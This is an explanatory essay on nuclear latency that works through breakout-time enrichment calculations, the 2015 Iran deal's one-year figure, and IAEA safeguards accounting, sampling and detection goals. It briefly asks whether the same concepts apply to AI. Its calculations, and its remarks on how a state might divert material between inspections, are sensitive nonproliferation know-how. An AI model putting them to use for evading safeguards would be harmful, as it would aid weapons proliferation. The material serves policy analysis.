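# Nuclear latency, breakout time and latent AI capability

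## What nuclear latency is and why it is hard to see

Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them fairly quickly. Analysts usually measure it by asking whether the state runs a plant that enriches uranium or one that separates plutonium, since a bomb needs one of those two materials. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 10 states that have obtained nuclear weapons and 32 that have had the latent capacity at some point. A government that has done the hardest part of the work and then stops there for decades may not want a bomb, may be waiting, or may be working in secret, and these can look much the same from outside.

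### The two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that share, typically in gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium in gaseous form so that the lighter and heavier isotopes drift apart. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. At 20% the material counts as highly enriched, and specialists generally take this as the lowest practicable level for a weapon. Weapon builders usually go above 90%, because a purer charge can be smaller. The centrifuges do the same thing to the gas whatever the owner means to do with the product, so a plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material if its operators feed the product through again. (Engineers measure the effort in separative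 work units, or SWU, which the calculation of breakout time depends on.)

Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so states make it in reactors. A uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. This happens in any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, including one built purely for electricity. The plutonium stays inside the intensely radioactive used fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. Reprocessing also has a civilian purpose, since operators can mix the recovered plutonium with uranium to make new fuel.

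The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear industries around the world, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out the possibility of a bomb. It sets this at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, in its safeguards glossary. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses.

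Getting the fissile material is usually the slowest step. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) reproduces a 2005 survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which found that 18 countries had taken an interest in centrifuge enrichment and seven had reached production, after 14 years on average. Nineteen had taken an interest in reprocessing and 13 had succeeded, after an average of 10 years. The last steps look quick by comparison. The IAEA estimates that a state holding plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal needs 7 to 10 days to make finished bomb components. Starting from pure oxides it needs one to three weeks, from used reactor fuel one to three months, and from low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

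In estimating those short times, however, the IAEA assumes that the state already has every conversion and manufacturing facility it needs, and that it has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the device. A state that has done none of this would need longer. Sagan describes a 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues that divided the work of building a first uranium bomb into 196 tasks and allowed about four years, even for a state that already had a prototype enrichment plant. Sagan thinks some of that time is unnecessary. Forty weeks to finalize the design may be normal for an American laboratory in peacetime, but a government in a hurry, with a simple or stolen design, could finish much faster.

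Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to build a bomb until it has enough weapons-grade material for one. Weaponization time is the further time it needs to turn that material into a working, deliverable weapon. A state can shorten weaponization time by doing design work before it decides to build. Breakout may be open, at plants that inspectors know about, or covert, at secret sites.

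### Latency, hedging, weapons programs and possession

Nuclear latency is the ability to build a nuclear weapon, whatever the government intends. A government is hedging if it deliberately keeps that option open. It has an active weapons program if it has gone further and set people to work on a bomb, and possession means that it has one.

Several countries do not fit a simple progression through these stages. Egypt started a weapons program in the 1960s with very little capability. By Sagan's account, President Nasser kept its budget small partly because the man in charge was an ally of his chief rival. South Africa went from having the bomb to being a latent state. It built six weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s, but in 2002 it still held at least 450 kg of highly enriched uranium under inspection. Germany belongs to the enrichment consortium URENCO, and almost nobody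 worries about it. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, contrasts Germany with Iran, whose closeness to a weapon and character of government both alarm him. He adds that latency is a continuum and that, in theory, almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it really wanted to.

Hedging is the hardest of these conditions to establish, because a hedging state and a state that only wants a secure supply of reactor fuel may build identical plants. Sagan, drawing on Itty Abraham's work, uses the term "nuclear ambivalence" to point out that a leadership may also be undecided, or divided, about what it wants the plants for. In that case, there is not yet a hidden decision for outsiders to find.

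Some governments may see an advantage in being able to build a nuclear weapon without building one. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA in the 2000s, said that a clever state does not need a weapon, only the capability, "and that is the best deterrence" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2004). This is usually called latent deterrence, which means discouraging an opponent through the ability to build weapons instead of through weapons already built. Whether it works is an open question, and ElBaradei gave no evidence for it in that remark.

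### The claim that 40 countries could build a bomb

ElBaradei is also the source of the best-known numbers on latency, and Sagan's chapter traces how others repeated them. In September 2004 ElBaradei told the IAEA's General Conference that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, "if they have the required fissile material" (enriched uranium or plutonium). Others soon dropped that condition. The Seattle Times' headline, *U.N. official says 40 nations capable of making nukes* (2004), described the know-how as capability, as did an Austrian government statement in 2007. In 2005 Greenpeace said that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons "in several months".

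Writers also misreported a second warning. In October 2006 ElBaradei spoke of "virtual nuclear weapon States", countries whose enrichment or reprocessing plants would let them convert to weapons in a very short time. In the speech, *Addressing Verification Challenges* (IAEA, 2006), he argued for multinational control of such plants so that the world would not end up with another 20 or 30 of these states. Several writers whom Sagan quotes reported that the 20 or 30 already existed.

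ElBaradei was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, though. CBS News' *Dozens Have Nuke Potential* reports an interview with *Le Monde*, apparently from 2003, in which he said that 35 to 40 countries could make a weapon "in just a few months" if they chose to break the treaty. Greenpeace's version is close to that, and Sagan's account of the misquotation does not mention the interview. The claim is unsound even if it came from the head of the agency, because a country with physicists and a research reactor but no means of making fissile material is years away from a bomb.

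Scholars made a similar mistake with more elaborate methods. In a 1984 book, Stephen Meyer scored countries on ten technical and economic indicators, such as steel, nitric acid and electrical capacity. He had no direct measure of whether a country had good enough nuclear engineers, so he checked whether it had run a research reactor for three years. For specialists in explosives and electronics, he checked whether it made cars, or assembled cars and made radios and television sets. He found 34 capable states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the list to 1992 and found 48, but he also dropped Meyer's requirement that a country have its own uranium deposits, because he assumed that anyone could buy uranium on the world market.

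These indexes underestimated North Korea. Stoll's model rated it incapable in 1992, after it had taken plutonium-bearing fuel out of its Yongbyon reactor. A revised index by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, published in 2007, still scored it short of full capability in 2001 and placed it below Trinidad and Tobago. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. Sagan argues that these indexes measure whether a country could build a bomb in the long run with no outside help, which he says no nuclear-armed state has done. Latency is how quickly a country could build a bomb from its current position, and that depends mainly on enrichment, reprocessing and large reactors.

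Some of the scholars who relied on the inflated counts concluded that the ability to build bombs had spread so widely that controls on nuclear technology were becoming less useful. If the counts are wrong, that argument loses its main support. Sagan claims only that, as of 2010, the treaty system had not produced dozens of states that could quickly and easily build nuclear weapons.

Researchers now count enrichment and reprocessing plants, which is a clear improvement, but the count doesn't show how long a state would need to build a bomb. Sagan doubts that any general measure can, and calls the search for one a chimera. In 1977 a team under Albert Wohlstetter judged that nine states, among them Japan, West Germany, Sweden and South Africa, could each have a weapon within a year. Of the nine, only South Africa ever built one. Estimates for a single country also differ. Outside observers often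 give Japan six months to a year, while an internal Japanese government study reportedly arrived at three to five years. Much of the disagreement is about what Japan would build, since the Japanese figure covered a breeder reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and the prototype of a warhead small enough for a missile.

### What outsiders can see and what they cannot

Most of the plants that give a country nuclear latency are publicly known. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 sensitive plants from 1939 to 2012, with their locations and dates of operation, and marks those that governments may have built in secret. At declared plants, the IAEA uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

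When IAEA analysts work out the paths by which a state could acquire bomb material, they do not judge whether it intends to take any of them. ElBaradei said in the 2006 speech that the agency was not equipped to read future intentions, and that intentions can change anyway. Some analysts would like to add intent to the assessment of a state's risk. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary by Alvin Chew, proposes doing so on the basis of intelligence and of the state's politics and region. That may well improve a judgement about this year, but it does much less for a judgement about the next government, which will inherit the same centrifuges.

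Weapon design is hard to see because it needs no large plant, and much of it needs no nuclear material. ElBaradei observed that centrifuge designs, and possibly weapon designs, could fit on a CD-ROM. He also complained that in Iran his inspectors could not look into research that did not directly involve nuclear material. They lacked the authority of an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

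States can also hide nuclear sites. ElBaradei told the IAEA General Conference in 2004 that Libya had failed to declare nuclear material, and the places where it processed and stored it, from the early 1980s until the end of 2003, and that it had received documents on weapon design (IAEA, 2004). Libya was a party to the treaty and under safeguards throughout. The agency has more powers now, but it still cannot give the same assurance about every state. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for 61 others it could reach that conclusion only about declared material. This reflects a limit on what inspectors could establish and does not imply that those 61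 states were hiding anything.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

No global treaty forbids nuclear latency. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and extended indefinitely in 1995, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

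The treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and lawyers and diplomats have long argued over the omission. Chew takes the common view that Article IV permits enrichment for civilian use. Ford rejects this and calls a general right to enrich a "pernicious idea" that has made the problem of latency worse. In practice, non-nuclear-weapon states including Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands enrich uranium under inspection. In 1977, Wohlstetter's team described the consequence as "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it".

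Article X also lets a member leave on three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council. The notice must state the extraordinary events that have put the member's supreme interests in danger. The member judges this for itself, and the text gives nobody a veto. The IAEA estimates that turning separated plutonium into bomb components takes less than three months, so a well-prepared state could in principle keep to the treaty until the day it left and have a weapon soon afterwards.

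An early plan for living with nuclear latency was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Ford recalls that under this plan other countries would have similar nuclear plants, so that a country that seized the plants on its soil would gain no lasting advantage. The plan did not rely on guards to prevent a seizure. Ford doubts that such an arrangement would be stable in a world without nuclear weapons. The first question is therefore whether and how rivals can manage latency for decades. The second is whether the answer also applies to artificial intelligence, where researchers now worry about actors that could quickly produce or release a dangerous system but have not done so. The slow step in making nuclear weapons involves large plants and kilograms of metal that inspectors can count, and it is far from obvious that AI has a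 comparable step.

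## How breakout time is calculated

To estimate breakout time for uranium, analysts first calculate how much enrichment work, measured in separative work units (SWU), a state would need to turn the uranium it already has into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. They then divide that by the amount of work its centrifuges can do in a year. Published estimates for the same country at the same date can differ by a factor of two because analysts use different inputs.

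### Separative work

A centrifuge plant takes in uranium hexafluoride, a gas, and sends out two streams. The product contains a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the waste, which engineers call tails, contains a smaller one. Write F, P and W for the masses of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and xF, xP and xW for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears on the way, so F = P + W. No uranium-235 disappears either, so F·xF = P·xP + W·xW. Together these give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

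F/P = (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

Effort needs a separate measure, and the degree of enrichment will not serve. The Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* gives the reason: a centrifuge full of a single pure isotope would run exactly as usual and enrich nothing. Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941 by giving each kilogram of uranium a value, V, that depends only on its composition, and counting a machine's work as the net value it adds:

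V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Separative work = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF)

V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure isotope, so both purifying the product and stripping uranium-235 from the tails count as work. The last term subtracts the feed's initial value. V is a pure number, so separative work is measured in kilograms. It measures effort, not energy, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) point out in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

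Suppose a state wants 1 kg of 90% uranium, starts from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves tails of 0.3%. It needs 0.897/0.00411, or about 218.2 kg of feed, and produces 217.2 kg of tails. With V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, the work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. Producing 25 kg takes roughly 4,800 SWU. This is close to a Los Alamos National Laboratory rule of thumb that going from natural uranium to 90% requires a capacity of about 5,000 SWU a year.

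If the state starts from 60% uranium and leaves tails enriched to 20%, it needs 0.70/0.40, or 1.75 kg of feed per kilogram of product. With V(0.60) = 0.081 and V(0.20) = 0.832, the work per kilogram is 1.758 + 0.624 − 0.142, or about 2.2 SWU. Producing 25 kg takes 56 SWU, a little over 1% of the work needed from natural uranium.

The physicist John Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates 5.3 SWU per kilogram from the same 60% feed. His figure differs because he enriches to 93% and leaves only 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. Leaving so little in the tails yields more bombs from a given stock, but a government in a hurry for its first bomb would accept rich tails and could enrich them again later.

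Little work remains at 60% because the plant has already removed nearly all the uranium-238. In natural uranium, each kilogram of uranium-235 comes with about 140 kg of uranium-238. At 5% enrichment it comes with 19 kg, at 20% with 4 kg, and at 60% with two-thirds of a kilogram. Six-sevenths of the uranium-238 is therefore gone by the time the uranium is fit for a power reactor, at about 5%. Holdren calculates that 71% of the separative work needed for 93% uranium is already done at 5%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts the share done by 20% at about 90%.

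### From work to time

A plant's capacity is the number of its machines times the output of each. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, produces about 1 SWU a year, and its IR-2m produces 3 to 5, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. Holdren gives 6 to 10 for Iran's newest machines and 50 for a typical Western commercial one. Producing 5,000 SWU a year therefore takes 5,000 IR-1s or 100 commercial machines.

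Analysts once disputed even the IR-1 figure. Arms Control Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009) covers a running debate about Iran's enrichment plants between analysts at the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Science and International Security, and finds no simple answer. The Arms Control Association thinks a decade of IAEA reports has since settled the figure fairly well, but the advanced centrifuges have no comparable public record.

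A plant that makes reactor fuel can switch quickly to making weapons-grade uranium. Wood and colleagues explain that each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas and can replace it in under an hour. Even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade. Operators can begin making highly enriched uranium within days by feeding the product through again (batch recycling). They can also connect the machines into longer chains, which takes longer to start but wastes less.

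The formula assumes that centrifuges are piped together perfectly, and real plants fall well short of this. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), David Albright and Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security correct the formula with computer simulations made with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. They model a four-step process that Pakistan's A.Q. Khan passed on to Iran, which enriches natural uranium to 3.5%, then to 20%, 60% and weapons grade. Before the 2015 deal, Iran had over 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and about 14 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. At 1 SWU per machine, the uncorrected formula gives a breakout time of less than a month, while their calculator gives 2.2 months.

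Others have found such corrections unnecessary. In *Greg Jones Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations*, Jones defended a two-month breakout estimate based on batch recycling at Iran's main plant. He denied assuming flawless machines and said he had assumed only that Iran would maintain the output it was already achieving.

Breakout time can also jump when a state's stock of low-enriched uranium falls below the amount needed. Albright and Burkhard calculate that producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,250 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at 3.5% enrichment, or 900 kg at 4.5%. A state with less must make up the difference by enriching natural uranium, which is the slowest step. Their estimate of Iran's breakout time ranged from 3.1 to 4.6 months, largely because nobody outside Iran knew the exact enrichment of its stock in early 2020.

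### The "one year" of the 2015 Iran deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 nuclear deal, allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and to keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%. The American government said that, for ten years, these limits would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A reader can reconstruct the one-year figure by hand.

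The 300 kg includes the fluorine, and the uranium in it weighs about 203 kg. The blog post *Coming Up Short*, a deliberately rough model from 2026, calculates enrichment in two stages. Enriching natural uranium to 3.67% takes about 4.7 SWU per kilogram of product. Enriching that to 90%, with 1.5% left in the tails, takes about 40 SWU and 41 kg of feed per kilogram of product. Iran would therefore need about 1,020 kg of 3.67% uranium to make 25 kg at 90%. It would already have 203 kg, and making the other 817 kg would require about 3,800 SWU. The final stage would require about 1,000 more. At 1 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 machines would finish in 11.4 months.

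The answer is so close to twelve months partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out two factors with opposite effects. Iran would have added machines during a breakout, shortening it, and its plants would have performed worse than the formula assumes, lengthening it. *Coming Up Short* assumes two more cascades (linked groups of about 170 machines) each month, which gives nine months, and then adds time for reconnecting the machines, which brings the total close to a year. It also treats the 300 kg as all uranium, which shortens its estimate by less than a month.

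The following table changes one input at a time in the calculation above, with no machines added later unless stated.

| Input changed | Months to 25 kg of 90% uranium |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4 |
| Each machine delivers 0.8 SWU a year | 14.2 |
| 1,000 IR-2m machines at 3.6 SWU also run from the first day | 6.6 |
| Tails of 0.4% instead of 0.3% in the first stage | 9.9 |
| No enriched uranium at the start | 13.6 |
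| 1,020 kg of 3.67% uranium at the start | 2.4 |
| 15 kg per bomb instead of 25 kg | 5.9 |
| 27.8 kg per bomb instead of 25 kg | 12.9 |

The last two rows are disputed. The IAEA's 25 kg refers to uranium-235 alone, which means 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, but most analysts use 25 kg of the whole material. More advanced designs may need only 15 kg, according to the Washington Institute. The row on tails depends on the state's choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* explains that a state in a rush can process uranium faster and waste more of the uranium-235, provided it has enough feed.

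The row with the IR-2ms matters most for the deal's reputation. Iran had about 1,000 IR-2ms, which the deal put in storage inside the country. Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalls only IR-1s, and seven to eight months if it reinstalls the IR-2ms too. They report that American energy officials and French officials privately acknowledged leaving the IR-2ms out. The official estimate of one year was therefore correct on the assumption that Iran would reinstall only IR-1s, which favoured the deal. Albright and Burkhard seem right that a state racing for a bomb would probably use its best equipment, though even seven months would have been a great improvement on the two months before the deal.

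The same limits would give a shorter breakout time today. *Coming Up Short* estimates four to five months, assuming that Iran installs six new cascades a month, a rate it sustained in 2025, with centrifuges of about 6 SWU each. Even if Iran began with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium, the model gives only six or seven months, provided that Iran had enough centrifuges on hand to install. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), State Department officials similarly judged that the breakout time after a return to the deal would have been under a year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Iran would keep that experience even if a deal removed its centrifuges and uranium.

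With a stock of 60% uranium, which Iran had by 2025, separation adds little to the breakout time. One cascade of 170 machines, at 6 SWU a year each, could do the 56 SWU of work needed for a first bomb in about 20 days. Holdren's lowest estimate of Iran's total capacity before the strikes of June 2025 is 60,000 SWU a year, enough to do that work in about eight hours. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the time at "probably less than one week". Most of that week must have been an allowance for setting up the machines and filling them.

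### The plutonium route

Plutonium involves no separative work, and its breakout time depends on how much the material has already been processed. The IAEA's conversion times, given earlier, run from days for metal to months for plutonium still inside used fuel. Pure compounds fall near the short end of the range for oxides and similar materials, and scrap and mixtures fall near the long end. These times exclude moving the material to the workshop, assembling the device, and any later steps. The IAEA uses the conversion times to decide how soon inspectors must be able to detect a diversion.

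Breakout time is a poor fit for plutonium programmes. A state that has stored enough separated plutonium of suitable quality for a weapon has a breakout time of zero, even if it has never designed one. A state with a reactor and no reprocessing plant may be years away. Iran was in the second position. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* estimated that its unfinished reactor at Arak would have produced one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. Under the deal, Iran agreed to redesign the reactor to produce less than 1 kg a year. At that rate, reaching the IAEA's figure of 8 kg would take more than eight years. (The Arms Control Association mistakenly gives the IAEA's figure as 4 kg, which would halve the time.) Iran also agreed to ship the plutonium abroad and not to reprocess for 15 years.

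### From material to a weapon

At the end of a uranium breakout, the state has a gas in cylinders. It must still turn the gas into a powder and then into metal, shape the metal into a core, and fit the core into an assembly of explosives and electronics that it has built separately. If it wants a missile warhead, it must also make all this small and light enough for the missile to carry.

Holdren reports that respectable estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon, once it had the material, range from a month to a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated one year in 2015, and a State Department official gave the same figure in April 2022. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress it would take "several months" but did not explain his assumptions. An Israeli assessment leaked in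 2020 put the time at about two years, according to the Arms Control Association. In *What Steps Must Iran Take to Construct Nuclear Weapons?*, Stricker draws on Albright and the former IAEA inspector Olli Heinonen to estimate six months for a crude device.

Some of these estimates are for different devices. A device that a state could set off in a test shaft is much easier to make than a reliable warhead for a ballistic missile. American estimates cover a device suitable for testing, and Stricker's covers a crude explosive. The estimates also differ in how much earlier work they assume Iran has done. The State Department's one-year estimate allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and assumed that Iran would close them in the fastest reasonable way. IAEA reports have indicated that Iran lacks a viable weapon design and a suitable detonation system, and it may also have little experience with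 uranium metal. An analyst who suspects that Iran secretly solved some of these problems will give a shorter estimate, and little public evidence exists to confirm or rule this out. The low end of Holdren's range, one month, looks plausible only for a state that has done nearly everything beforehand.

The time to a finished weapon also depends on whether the state can enrich the uranium and prepare the weapon at the same time. If it can, the longer job determines the total. In 2015 American intelligence assumed that Iran could do both at once, so a year for each made about one year in total. By 2022 American officials put enrichment at as little as one week and weaponization still at about a year. On those figures, the breakout time had fallen from a year to a week, but the time to a finished weapon had barely changed. More of that time now fell after the material was ready, which Albright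 and Burkhard argue is the worst time to try to intervene. A state can do the remaining work in small secret workshops, and outsiders might learn of its success only from a test.

Albright and Burkhard allow for broken centrifuges and inefficient operation but not for every kind of problem Iran's program has had, and they describe their result as a realistic minimum. A breakout time of three months therefore means that the state would probably need at least three months, not that it would succeed in that time.

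Few governments would take such a risk for one untested bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* calls it highly improbable that Iran would leave the NPT with a single weapon, and *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, by Lincy and Milhollin, assumes an arsenal of at least five warheads, which was Iran's original goal. Under the deal's limits, five bombs would take much longer than one. By the calculation above, 5,060 IR-1s would need about five and a half years to produce the 125 kg of enriched uranium required. Starting from 60% uranium, the same amount takes about 219 kg of feed and 280 SWU, which is still a trivial amount of work. The objection that nobody breaks out for one bomb is therefore a good answer to alarm over a state with a small stock, but it has almost no force when the state has a large stock at 60%.

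### The dispute over the measure

Negotiators liked breakout time because they could turn it into limits. Once they had agreed on one year, they could trade centrifuges against kilograms of uranium and see at once how each concession affected breakout time. Inspectors could later count the centrifuges and measure the uranium. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American negotiating goals. Brookings' commentary, which favoured the deal, conceded that reasonable people could doubt whether an open dash for a bomb was a realistic enough danger to base policy on.

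That doubt is the critics' main complaint. During the talks, FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) warned that a "seemingly tangible metric" would become the chief selling point to a sceptical Congress. The calculation assumes that the state uses its declared plants, in front of inspectors, but American intelligence thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service concludes that the one-year figure did not completely measure Iran's potential to build weapons.

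Secret centrifuge plants are hard to find. Wood and colleagues note that a typical one uses about as much power per square metre as a food-service building, too little to show up in infrared images. The traces of gas it leaks are undetectable beyond a few kilometres. Albright and Burkhard calculate a breakout time of 3.1 months for a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, but they assume it is supplied with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere. If that uranium came from declared stocks, inspectors might notice it was missing. Starting from natural uranium, the same plant would need over five months even by the ideal formula.

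The physicist R. Scott Kemp takes the argument furthest in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. If Kemp is right, limits on declared plants block the route that a determined state needs least. He concludes that policy should shift to addressing why states want weapons. Jenkins notes that American specialists have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the technology or address the motives.

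Kemp's evidence is strong on whether states can build centrifuges but weaker on how fast they can do it. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he acknowledges that a state must still know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. In the survey described earlier, states that succeeded took 14 years on average to go from first interest to production, which gives intelligence services many chances to discover a program. American and IAEA officials have said they were confident of detecting a secret Iranian effort, and neither the American government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran secretly produced bomb material. But their confidence doesn't prove they would succeed, and a state has less need for secret plants if it can produce bomb material quickly at declared ones. Limits on declared plants have some value if they push a government towards the slower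 option of building secret plants.

Breakout time also cannot show which countries are most dangerous. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculate that one unit of a large commercial plant, suitably reconfigured, could produce 17 significant quantities a month, or about one every two days. Judged by breakout time alone, a country with such a plant is as alarming as Iran in 2025. A change in breakout time also does not show that a country's intentions have changed. Between May 2019 and June 2020, Iran's breakout time fell from about a year to between three and six months. The Arms Control Association notes that the State Department still found no work on a weapon in that period, and that Iran announced each step in advance, apparently to win relief from sanctions. It adds that treating the end of the breakout period as the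 last chance to act can become an argument for military strikes.

These criticisms weaken breakout time as a prediction much more than as a way to set limits for plants that inspectors can visit. It remains the best tool available for setting those limits, but it depends on inspection, because the number of machines, their output and the size of the stock come mostly from IAEA reports. The agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the strikes of June 2025. In May 2026 Holdren could still calculate the separative work as exactly as before, but he called it impossible to say how long Iran would need, because nobody could say publicly how many centrifuges had survived or how much of the uranium Iran could reach.

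## How inspectors watch for a breakout

The inspections that inform breakout estimates start from the state's own declarations. Under the comprehensive agreement that the NPT requires of members without nuclear weapons, a government reports all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme and describes the design of each plant. It must send preliminary details of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and inspectors later check the finished building against the declared design. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, the IAEA applies safeguards only under agreements that cover specific items, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

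### Accounts, seals and cameras

For each plant, or part of a plant, inspectors check an account that resembles a shop's stocktaking. The IAEA calls the discrepancy "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should end with 120 kg. If the operator can find only 118.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg. At a reactor, MUF should be zero because the material sits in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. A plant that processes powder, liquid or gas almost never balances exactly, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and material sticks to the equipment.

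Inspectors cannot measure everything, so they measure a random sample. The IAEA works out the size of the sample with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The number of containers inspectors must check depends on how many there are, how many a state would have to empty to get the amount in question, and the accepted chance of missing a diversion (the removal of declared material for a weapon or an unknown purpose). If a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state would have to empty four to get one significant quantity. Inspectors must check 44 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one empty can, but need to check only six for a 20% chance. The IAEA uses 90%, 50% and 20% as its high, medium and low detection probabilities. A state might instead take 80 grams from every can, which a quick check would miss, so inspectors measure some of the cans much more precisely.

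Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Simpler seals carry unique markings that inspectors can verify later. Electronic seals monitor a loop, often of fibre-optic cable, and log every opening. If the seals are intact and the camera record is complete, inspectors do not need to measure the same stock again. A broken seal does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors have to measure the stock to find out.

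### When the warning can come too late

Inspectors visit more often where a state could turn its nuclear material into a weapon sooner. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA set goals for how quickly it should detect a sudden diversion, and said detection times should roughly match the conversion times given earlier. The last column below shows the goal minus the shortest conversion time.

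| Material | Detection goal | Conversion time | Longest delay after the metal parts are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 1 month | 7–10 days | About 3 weeks |
| The same, as oxide or another unirradiated compound | 1 month | 1–3 weeks | About 3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 3 months | 1–3 months | 2 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 1 year | 3–12 months | 9 months |

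In every row of the table, a state could finish the metal parts before the inspectors were due to detect that material was missing. Its chances would be best if it diverted the material just after an inspection. Even if the warning came on time, other governments might have almost no response window, which is the time to act before the breakout succeeds.

The goals, like the conversion times, assume that the state has everything else it needs for the bomb ready. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes this assumption. The warning would be more useful against a less prepared state. Even so, the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium is too long for a country with centrifuges. Under the limits of the 2015 deal, a stock of about a tonne of this uranium would have cut Iran's breakout time to under three months, so inspectors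 have to visit an enrichment plant far more often than once a year.

The IAEA may accept slower detection in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material, so latent states with that conclusion can receive lighter checks on their declared stocks. The agency now tailors its targets to each state, based on the state's nuclear industry, how well it cooperates and what access it allows. This is a sensible use of a limited number of inspectors, but it makes the conclusion about undeclared material more important.

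### Measurement error at large plants

Suppose a reprocessing plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, with an overall measurement error of 1%. That error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors cannot treat every discrepancy of 80 kg as a diversion. If the 1% measurement error is one standard deviation, the accounts would be off by more than 80 kg in about one year in three even if nothing were diverted. Analysts therefore usually set the threshold at two or three standard deviations, here 160 or 240 kg. If a state removed 240 kg, enough for 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure, the discrepancy would have only an even chance of exceeding the higher threshold. To have the same chance of detecting a diversion of 8 kg, inspectors would need the plant to measure its yearly output to within about 0.03%.

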